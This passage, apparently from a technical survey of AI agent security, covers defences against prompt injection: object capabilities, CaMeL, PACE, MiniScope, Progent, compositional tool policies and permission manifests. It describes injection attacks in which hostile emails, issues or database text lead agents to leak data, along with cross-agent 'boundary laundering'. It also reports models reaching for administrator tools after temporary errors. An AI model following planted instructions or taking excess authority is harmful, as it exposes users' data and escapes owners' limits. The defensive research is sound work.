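How predictable a system is therefore depends on how its rights are structured. An agent with a fixed list of tools is a simple case, so the label rule takes little time to apply. An agent that can install connectors, write its own tools and create new credentials is closer to the general model. For most agents, though, the label rule is quick mainly because it assumes that the agent's model can connect everything to everything, and this assumption can make the answer too broad to be useful.

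### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains how a program can do damage with rights it legitimately holds. It describes events that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

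The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy considered having the compiler reject any file name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Checking only for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program specify whether it was using its own rights or the customer's. This worked for the compiler, but other programs needed to manage more than two sets of rights.

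Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sets of rights, one from Tymshare and one from the customer, and no way to specify which set to use. An agent that reads a hostile email is in much the same position.

| Step | Hardy's compiler | An agent with a mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's request | A customer names the billing file as the place for output | A stranger's email asks for copies of private correspondence |
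| The deputy's own rights | A licence to write in SYSX | Credentials to read and send the user's mail |
| The check | The operating system checks the compiler's licence | The mail server checks the agent's credentials |
| The result | The compiler overwrites the bills | The agent sends the correspondence to the stranger |

The agent is easier to misuse than the compiler. Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, and the compiler's code determined what happened to that file, but a stranger who emails the agent can propose a series of actions using any tool it has. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a hostile GitHub issue, then leaks cloud credentials and deletes a project's history. Because the agent runs with all the developer's privileges, the logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate.

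### Object capabilities

The compiler and the mail agent both have ambient authority, which means their rights apply to everything they do, whoever prompted it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a door that opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. Because the programs don't have to select a right for each action, they can use a right without specifying its purpose.

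An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Dennis and Van Horn described the basic model in 1966. With object capabilities, Hardy's compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no reference to it, and knowing its name would not give them access.

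Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The `cp` command receives two file names as text, so it has to run with the user's rights to every file the user might name. When the user instead runs `cat` with its input and output redirected, the command shell opens the two files and passes `cat` a direct connection to each. On today's systems `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it could do this job with only those two connections.

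A program in a pure object-capability system can affect only what it holds references to. It can pass a reference only to a recipient it also has a reference to, so Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she can already reach both. Two groups with no references between them can never become connected, because no program can reach both. An analyst can use this to prove that a program can't reach a given resource.

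Alice can also narrow a reference before passing it on. She might give Bob a small program that forwards requests to read Carol's data but refuses requests to change it. If she keeps a switch that turns off the forwarding, she can later withdraw access from Bob and anyone he has shared it with. The technique dates from 1974, but research on agents has made little use of such ideas. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, mostly on agent security, and identified withdrawing rights as one of the field's weak areas.

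For the furniture delivery, the host could give the model a reference that lets it read only messages from the shop and another that lets it add one event to the calendar. A stranger's message would not reach the prompt unless the stranger forged the shop's address or sent it from the shop's account. Even then, the model could not send mail, because it would have no reference for doing so.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that object capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy. A program still has to keep track of what each reference is for. This is a serious weakness in an agent, because a hostile message may lead the model to misuse a reference that lets it email anyone. The owner has to narrow what the reference allows or keep hostile text away from whatever decides how to use the reference.

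### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish between permission, which is what a program may do directly, and authority, which is what it can cause, including through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, Bob has the authority to learn what is in the file even though he has no permission to read it.

A list of tools is mainly a record of permissions. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no permission to publish software, but it could write to a cache that a publishing job later read. This gave it some authority over releases that its list of tools did not show.

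Authority can also be narrower than the permissions suggest, as with an email tool whose code accepts only three recipients. An analyst who looks only at the connections would conclude that the agent might be able to email anyone, while one who has read the code can set a tighter limit. Miller and Shapiro recommend analysing only the connections for potential adversaries, and taking the code into account for programs whose behaviour the analyst has good reason to trust. An agent's model should be treated as a potential adversary, so the limits on what it can do should be worked out from its connections alone.

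### How the list of reachable outcomes shrinks

Under ambient authority, a defender has to assume that the model can pass any tool's output to any tool, including the same one. The furniture agent's four tools therefore have 4 × 4 = 16 possible flows.

If T is the set of tools and F(q) is the set of flows that the host allows for request q, then:

- under ambient authority, F(q) = T × T for every request
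- with specific grants and data tracking, F(q) contains only the flows that the request needs

To put the delivery date in the calendar, the agent needs a flow from the search to the message reader and another from the message reader to the calendar. If the host allows only these two of the 16 flows, neither of which leads to the email sender, theft by email is not reachable during this request, even though the inventory still has every label needed for theft. A false message from the shop's address could still put the wrong date in the calendar.

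If the user then asks the agent to email the date to a flatmate, the host has to allow data to flow from the mailbox to the email-sending tool. The tool's label is now too coarse to distinguish theft from legitimate use, because the difference depends on who chose the recipient and what the message contains. The host has to track where each value came from. It can accept an address that the user typed, but it should refuse one that came from a stranger's email or ask the user to approve it.

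When each action needs a specific grant, the agent's attack surface depends on the request, and a hostile message can exploit only the flows open when the agent reads it. Over a year of varied requests, an office assistant may need most of the possible flows at some point, so the full inventory still describes the worst that could happen if enforcement failed.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies these ideas to an agent. It uses two language models, following a design by Willison. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The two can be copies of the same model.

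Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of a user who asks for a summary of all job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on the messaging service Slack. The database of applicants contains a hostile instruction to email the details to an outside address. They ran this with three cooperating agents, but a single agent is easier to follow. Its privileged model would write a short program like this:

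```
info = query_sql("all job applicants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", info)
send_slack_message(to="Julie", text=summary)
```

An interpreter executes these lines. It runs the database query and stores the result as `info`, with a tag recording where it came from. The privileged model does not see the result, so the hostile instruction cannot make it add another step.

The quarantined model then reads the applicants' details, including the hostile instruction. It may follow the instruction, but the most it can do is produce a bad summary. The interpreter also tags the summary, because it was derived from database records.

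Before sending the Slack message, the interpreter checks the owner's policies. A policy might prohibit sending applicants' data to anyone outside the recruitment team. The interpreter can apply it because it tracks the text's source and recipient. If Julie is on the team, the interpreter sends the message. The attacker receives no data because no line in the program sends an email.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are records attached to data that the interpreter checks before allowing a call, rather than object capabilities in the classic sense. The fixed program prevents hostile text from adding steps, while the policies limit what hostile text can do within the existing steps. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whichever address the database gave for the recruitment manager, an attacker who changed that address could have redirected the message without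 changing the program, and only a policy could have blocked the message.

### CaMeL's results and cost

CaMeL's main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in an office workspace, a bank, a messaging service and a travel agency. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while agents completed a comparable share of their tasks.

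Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that an orchestrating agent gives work to two to four specialists. They tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The benefit varied widely between models. CaMeL cut the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are too weak to measure how much CaMeL would help such a model.

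The drop in task performance was clearer. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. The researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool's description, and the owner of a real agent would have to do the same.

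### How the protection fails between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL can fail to protect a group of agents even when it protects each agent individually. In their full version of the Slack request, the orchestrator requested the applicants' details from a database agent, had the quarantined model summarise them, and then instructed a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The orchestrator included the summary, with the hostile text, in that instruction.

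The notification agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted user's request. Its privileged model read the hostile text and wrote a program to message Julie and email the applicants' data to the attacker. All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but the record of where the text came from was lost when the text passed between agents. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". The orchestrator had no email tool, so its permissions did not show what hostile text could cause through it.

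The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output. No attacks succeeded in the paper's tests. On the professional tasks, the success rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

A defender can apply this result without using CaMeL. If one agent in the inventory can call another, the row for the second agent should record whether that agent receives outside text as data or as instructions.

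### PACE checks each call before it runs

CaMeL fixes the steps before the agent has seen any data. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead lets the model decide as it goes along and checks each tool call just before it runs. The name stands for Provenance-Aware Capability Enforcement, where provenance means the record of where data came from.

For the Slack request, PACE would first turn the user's words into a grant to send the applicants' details to Julie. A grant can specify a purpose, resource, particular arguments, budget and expiry date, and limit how far the agent may delegate the task. PACE creates the grant only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes later can widen it.

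When the model proposes a call, PACE freezes the arguments so that they cannot change between the check and the action. It looks up the origin of each argument and lists the call's effects, such as sending a message to a particular address. It then makes two checks:

- The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it works out the cheapest way to cut the route, which in practice usually means blocking the call.
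- The effect check compares each effect with the grant. It has nine conditions, including confidentiality, budget and whether the grant is still current.

After the call, PACE records what happened so the next check can trace the new data. If hostile text in the database led the model to propose an email to a stranger, the call would fail the effect check because the grant covers only a message to Julie.

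Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. They made 79 comparisons with other defences, each for one model and one group of attacks. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of them and tied for the lowest in 14. The table shows the results for two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, then the agent's score on its ordinary tasks.

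| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% / 63.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 60.5% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% / 65.0% | 5.5% / 3.8% | 0.1% / 63.6% |
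| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% / 74.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 73.6% |

CaMeL does much worse here than in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the models and from counting only the most effective group of attacks. Li and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they may have spent less effort on making it work well. CaMeL blocked most attacks on AgentDyn, but the agents completed almost none of their tasks, and a defence that stops an agent from working will also stop most attacks.

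PACE's proofs cover a stricter version of the system than the one used in all its experiments. In the strict version, a call stays blocked if the path check blocks it. The looser version can restore such a call if the effect check approves it, and can repair some calls without checking them again.

The researchers also switched parts of PACE on and off across 1,167 cases. The results suggest they loosened it because the strict version would probably have been unusable on AgentDyn. With the path check alone, the score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6%, and the AgentDyn score fell from 66.7% to zero. The path check rejected 5,842 of 6,647 recorded AgentDyn calls (88%), and the agents could work only because the effect check restored some of them.

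The effect check alone did better, stopping every AgentDojo attack in this test and keeping the score on ordinary tasks at 64.6%. This is encouraging for defenders because checking whether the user's request covers an action is simpler than tracing every piece of data. But even the full system halved the AgentDyn score in this test, from 66.7% to 33.3%, although the loss on the complete benchmark was under three points.

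Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an attacker that adapted to its responses. The attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

### Policies, false answers and open-ended requests

Someone has to decide what each of these systems allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, because their choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Their figures therefore measure only the benefit of fixing the program in advance. Li and colleagues used policies and lists of effects specific to each benchmark. The owner of an office assistant would have to do similar work for every connector, such as deciding who may receive data from each table of customer records.

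The list of effects also has to be right. PACE's guarantees do not cover effects that a tool hides, such as the weather tool's reporting of each query to an analytics service, so the defender still has to read the tools' code. PACE's search for secrets recognises several ways of encoding a password, but it misses secrets that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

Hostile text can also do harm without causing a forbidden action. In the Slack example, it could lead the quarantined model to write that a strong candidate had withdrawn. The summary would go to the right person through the right channel, and Julie might then reject the candidate. CaMeL tracks where the summary came from but cannot determine whether it is true.

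If a program has several branches, an attacker can also influence which one runs. Suppose the user asks an agent to refund customers whose complaints describe a broken product and to send an apology to the rest. The program must contain both actions, so a dishonest customer can get a refund by claiming the product was broken, without adding any step the user hadn't approved.

The hardest requests ask the agent to act on what it reads, such as "follow the instructions in this document". In the LayerX demonstration, the user asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". CaMeL's privileged model cannot plan those steps because it never sees the calendar. PACE lets the model read the calendar first, but it still has to turn a vague request into a grant. A narrow grant would prevent the agent from doing the work, while a grant that covers anything a calendar entry might ask for would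 also cover the attacker's entry. The host could list the proposed actions for the user to approve. Approval would turn a stranger's text into the user's own instruction, so the user would have to read the list carefully each time.

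## Limiting tools to what the task needs

When a request is vague, it is hard to grant an agent only the tools and access it needs, but the agent's owner can still remove those the request clearly doesn't need. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each part of a system should have only the rights its job requires.

Even without agents, organisations seldom limit permissions to what a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Excess permissions persist because their holders rarely use them, so they seldom cause visible trouble. Agents make them more dangerous because hostile text can lead an agent to use a permission that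 its owner has forgotten.

### Four ways to limit an agent

The table applies four kinds of limit to the office assistant from the sample inventory, starting with the strongest.

| Limit | Example | Labels that disappear | Effect on data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a connector | Remove the email sender and the URL fetcher | "Sends data out", from the whole inventory | Impossible if there is no other exit |
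| Narrow a credential | Let the mail login read messages but not send them | All the email sender's labels | Impossible through the mail account, but not through the URL fetcher |
| Offer fewer tools for each task | Offer only the database tool for a question about a customer | All labels of the hidden tools, until the task ends | Impossible during the task if the host enforces the selection |
| Check each call against a policy | Allow email only to addresses the user typed | Usually none | Harder, though a strict policy can make particular thefts impossible |

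Removing a connector is the easiest limit to verify, because the model cannot call a tool that isn't there. A narrower credential is nearly as strong, since the outside service rejects disallowed calls whatever the model does, as in Supabase's read-only mode. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for preventing misuse before trying to detect it, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have.

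Offering fewer tools for each task is more flexible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which filters the tools again at every step. The host has to choose the tools without letting hostile text influence the choice. Credentials for the hidden tools may still be on the machine, where an agent with a shell could find them.

Many agents have no check on individual calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools to expose, but none authorises each call by default. The paper proposes adding a gate that blocks every call it cannot authorise.

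### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Narrowing credentials by hand is tedious. Google Calendar alone has 17 OAuth scopes covering 37 methods, the individual operations a program can call. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds the smallest sufficient set of scopes for each request.

MiniScope builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's documentation. One scope ranks above another if it allows all of the other's methods and some more. A scope's name is a poor guide to its rank. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading events allows fewer methods than the scope for reading only public events.

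Several scopes may allow the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37. MiniScope gives each scope v a cost, which is the number of methods it allows, and minimises the total:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the selected scopes must cover every method in the agent's plan. Suppose a plan involves reading events and settings. If a scope for events has a weight of 4, a scope for settings has a weight of 2 and a broad scope covering both has a weight of 10, MiniScope selects the two narrow scopes, for a total weight of 6.

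Under MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions. When its plan needs a new scope, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the session, or always. MiniScope checks every call and keeps the user's credentials, so the model never handles them.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent first gets permission to read mail. The email contains a hostile instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent's new plan requires permission to delete mail as well as send it. MiniScope prompts the user, who can see that deletion was not part of the request.

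This protection depends on the user reading the prompt. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. MiniScope also does not prevent attacks that stay within an approved scope. For example, once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, hostile text can still change the recipient.

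The December 2025 version of the study measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the user's effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the user's habits.

The researchers also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read functions, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including some for changing and deleting email. MiniScope found that permissions covering 32 methods would have been enough.

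Language models are less reliable at this job. When Zhu and colleagues had models choose the scopes, commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. AuthBench, a 2026 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, tests whether models can write a minimal permission set before they start a task. According to Tu and Tu, leading models tested on AuthBench both leave out access the task needs and include unnecessary access.

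Sometimes no single permission is the smallest that suffices for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be just sufficient without either containing the other. For example, one might cover the calendar and contacts, and another the calendar and files. MiniScope can choose between them by counting methods, but the count does not reflect whether the owner would rather expose contacts or files.

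An agent can also keep a permission after the last time it needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over a whole session. In MiniScope, a user who chooses "Always allow" while clearing out old mail gives the agent the right to delete mail in every later session.

### Progent and the privilege that defences leave open

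Limits on tools and scopes can't block an attack that needs the same tool as the user's task. In one AgentDojo task, an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Hostile text in the notice tells the agent to redirect the user's Spotify payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same payment tool and differ only in their arguments.

Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the arguments an agent can pass to tools as well as the tools it can call. For each task, a model writes a policy listing the permitted tools and argument values, and updates it as results arrive. Progent blocks any call outside the policy.

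*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unnecessary privilege Progent and four other defences still allow. An ordinary attack test can make a weak defence look good, because a model that ignores the hostile text never proposes the harmful call. *Ajar* presents the call directly to the defence and records whether it would be allowed.

Sharma and colleagues generated 3,551 different calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, some necessary and some not. Each unnecessary call c has a weight w(c), from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. The leakage is the weighted share of unnecessary calls that the defence allows:

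leakage = Σ w(c) over allowed unnecessary calls / Σ w(c) over all unnecessary calls

The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls. An attack is open if the defence would allow every call the attacker needs. The first and last rows are reference points that the researchers derived from the benchmark's own answers.

| Defence | Leakage | Open attacks | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
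|---|---|---|---|
| Only the necessary tools, with any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% / 89.0% |
| AC4A, one access policy per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% / 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% / 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% / 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant, a model that judges each call | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% / 74.2% |
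| Only the necessary tools and arguments | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

Even if an agent had only the tools each task needs, 99 attacks (16%) would still be possible. Limiting the tools' arguments just as precisely would block all but one of these, but nobody writing a policy for a real task knows in advance exactly which tool calls it will require.

Progent left about 6% of attacks open without reducing the share of tasks completed. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its policies, Progent left 36 attacks open and completion fell by 5.2 percentage points. Updating the policy during the task also helped, since leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1% when the researchers froze Progent's first policy.

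Progent's policies can still be too loose. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct amount of 1,200 but would also have allowed 0.01. The policies can also become too tight. Progent sometimes refused a legitimate call that it had allowed earlier in the same task.

The differences in leakage between Progent, CaMeL, AC4A and Permission Assistant could be due to chance, but the share of tasks that agents complete with them differs greatly. Progent and AC4A leak almost the same amount, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. The figures for auto mode cover fewer calls, because the model did not always issue the call the researchers wanted to test. An attack that is left open may still fail if the agent ignores the hostile text.

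### Combining the limits of every tool in a chain

A defence that checks each call separately can approve a harmful sequence. In *STAC* (2025), Jing-Jing Li and colleagues built attacks from several requests that each looked harmless. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that each prompt rated below 2% for harmfulness, but the full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. The strongest defence reduced this by only 28.8%.

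An attacker can spread these attacks over a conversation, so they do not need a hidden instruction in a document. Schneider and colleagues also cite *ChainFuzzer* (2026), in which Jiangrong Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 flaws. Of these, 302 (83%) required more than one tool.

The system that Schneider and colleagues published in July 2026 gives every tool a policy and combines the policies before a session starts. Each policy includes the highest sensitivity of data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data out, the network zones it can run in and how long a session may last. For tools 1 to n, the main calculations are:

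sensitivity of the session = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

permitted zones = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

maximum duration = min(τ₁, …, τₙ)

Adding a tool to a session can make its limits stricter but never looser. For example, if a session combines a file reader that handles confidential data with a web client that sends data out, the system rejects the session before either tool runs, because it would have both confidential data and a way to send it out.

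The system has to check the full set of tools because checking pairs can miss a conflict. For example, one tool might be able to run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but all three can't run in the same zone.

A second check covers what the agent reads during the session. If a supposedly public web service returns a record that must not leave the company, the system marks the whole session with the same restriction. It ends the session if the agent then tries to use a tool that sends data out.

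The main drawback is how much the system blocks. Schneider and colleagues tested it on 32 tools with 16 policies between them:

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Sets of three blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default, in which all tools must have the same sensitivity level | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Alternative, in which levels can mix if sensitive data cannot leave | 42.5% | 60.5% |

In both modes, the email sender was incompatible with every other policy, so an assistant could not look something up in a company wiki and email the answer. These percentages depend on the policies in the test, and a company could write less restrictive ones. The researchers accept unnecessary blocks because a company can correct them but cannot undo a leak.

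The paper does not test the system against attacks or measure how many tasks agents could complete with it. The system should stop a sequence of actions that ends by sending confidential data outside. It is less suited to preventing sabotage, since its rules concern where data can go. The alternative mode lets an agent use a wiki reader and a command shell together, so a hostile wiki page could still lead the agent to run harmful commands.

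### Whether models choose the weaker tool

An agent would need fewer limits if the model reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks.

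In the benchmark, the three ordinary tools return a temporary error when the agent first tries them. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three. Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Errors made the models more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The models often used administrator rights in response to a temporary outage, which does not justify using them.

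General safety training did not reliably help models avoid unnecessarily powerful tools. Choosing a limited tool for a legitimate request is a different skill from refusing a harmful one. For one small Qwen model, safety training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of unnecessarily powerful choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) tested a simple remedy on eight models. They added a note showing each tool's privilege to its description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They compared this with an instruction to follow least privilege, with the note and instruction together, and with an irrelevant note about response times. In this version of the benchmark, an ordinary tool always worked on the second attempt.

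The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show why the choice of measure matters.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
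| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes about privilege alone halved the benchmark's main measure, but mostly because the model tried each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction, which includes advice to retry, led the model to avoid powerful tools more often. The irrelevant notes did not improve the main measure for any model, so the benefit came from the information about privilege.

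Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but a user would probably prefer the model to try again.

Training can target the behaviour directly. In August 2026, Tu and Tu published a method that scores everything an agent does during a task on six kinds of authority: writing, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes. If z is the highest level the agent reaches on each and r is the level the task needs, then:

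excess authority = max(z − r, 0), separately for each of the six

An agent that reads a bug report and suggests a fix doesn't need write access, so editing the file counts as excess. If the task is to copy the report into a database, the agent needs write access and isn't penalized for using it.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. It completed 98.5% of runs without excess authority or other violations, up from 64.4%. The share of runs in which it succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%.

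The improvement barely transferred to ToolPrivBench, where the rate of choosing unnecessarily powerful tools went from 45.2% to 45.0%. After training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, the rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction. The training worked mainly in settings like those it covered. The main results also come from the best of three training runs.

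None of these three studies measured whether restraint reduces successful prompt injections. A model that tends to choose less powerful tools may do less damage by accident, but the powerful tools are still available to an attacker who can get the model to use them. Restraint therefore doesn't remove any labels from the inventory, and the owner should remove powerful tools that the task doesn't need.

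### When the task needs every label

Least privilege can't remove every risk, however well it is enforced, because some tasks need a dangerous combination of tools. To answer a customer's complaint, for example, the office assistant must read the complaint (untrusted content), look up the order (private data) and email the customer (sending data out). Together these abilities form the lethal trifecta, and the assistant can't do the job without all three.

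The owner can still limit the tools' arguments and the data they can reach. A policy could allow email only to the customer's registered address, but that is not enough if the customer is the attacker. A malicious customer could use the complaint to ask for other customers' records, and the assistant would send them to an approved address. The database credential should therefore give access only to that customer's records. The assistant would still have all three labels, but its emails to the registered address could leak only what the customer may already see.

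Some arguments have to come from untrusted text. In the rent task, the landlord's notice determines the new amount, so a policy can fix the payment and its recipient but not the exact amount. The user could set a maximum increase, such as 10%, and require their own approval for anything larger. This would limit the loss from a false notice but not prevent it.

### Splitting the work between agents

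Another option is to divide the tools between two agents. One reads the complaint but cannot access customer records or send email. The other can do both but never sees the complaint, so neither agent has the full trifecta by itself.

The benefit of separating the reader from the sender depends on what passes between them. A written summary from the reader can carry the attacker's instructions, as happened between the CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, and the sender then has the full trifecta. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing long chains of tools into shorter ones that the system can approve separately, but this has the same weakness if free text passes from one chain to the next.

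The owner can restrict the channel by having the reader fill in a form with an order number and one of four categories, such as "late" or "damaged". A program between the agents should reject anything else. The category can carry at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), which is too little for an instruction. The answers can still be false, so the program should also check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote.

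Messages to the reader need limits too. If the reader can open web pages, it has a way to send data out, and hostile text could lead it to question the sender about private records. Even yes-or-no answers could reveal a 16-digit card number. The number has 10¹⁶ possible values, so 54 answers are enough to identify it, because 2⁵⁴ is larger than 10¹⁶. The owner should block replies to the reader or strictly limit their number and subject.

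A narrow channel makes the agents less useful. For example, a customer may write that the sofa arrived on time but in the wrong colour, and that the driver left it with a neighbour. This may not fit any of the four categories, so the form needs a fifth option that sends such complaints to a person.

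## Permission manifests and changes after approval

An owner who has limited an agent's tools also needs to record the limits and check that they still hold over time. A permission manifest is a machine-readable file that lists the resources a tool or server may use, such as files, network addresses and passwords. Every Android app includes one, and Kirin's rules for dangerous combinations used only the information in that manifest.

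A manifest gives little protection unless something outside the program it describes enforces it. A phone's operating system blocks an app from using the camera if the app's manifest doesn't list that permission. MCP has no equivalent. Its tool annotations are only hints from the server's author, and a server running on the user's machine usually has all the user's permissions.

### AgentBound's manifest and container

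In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) present a manifest format for MCP servers and a program that enforces it. To choose the permissions, they collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and worked out which Android permissions each use would need. They then compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, and added some for desktop software. The final list has 18 permissions.

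| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read clipboard, write clipboard |

A server's manifest briefly describes the server and specifies which permissions from this list it needs. The permissions are general, so "read files" does not specify which files. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders, web addresses and environment variables (settings where programs often keep keys). The server's developer can fill in details that never change, such as the one address a weather server contacts.

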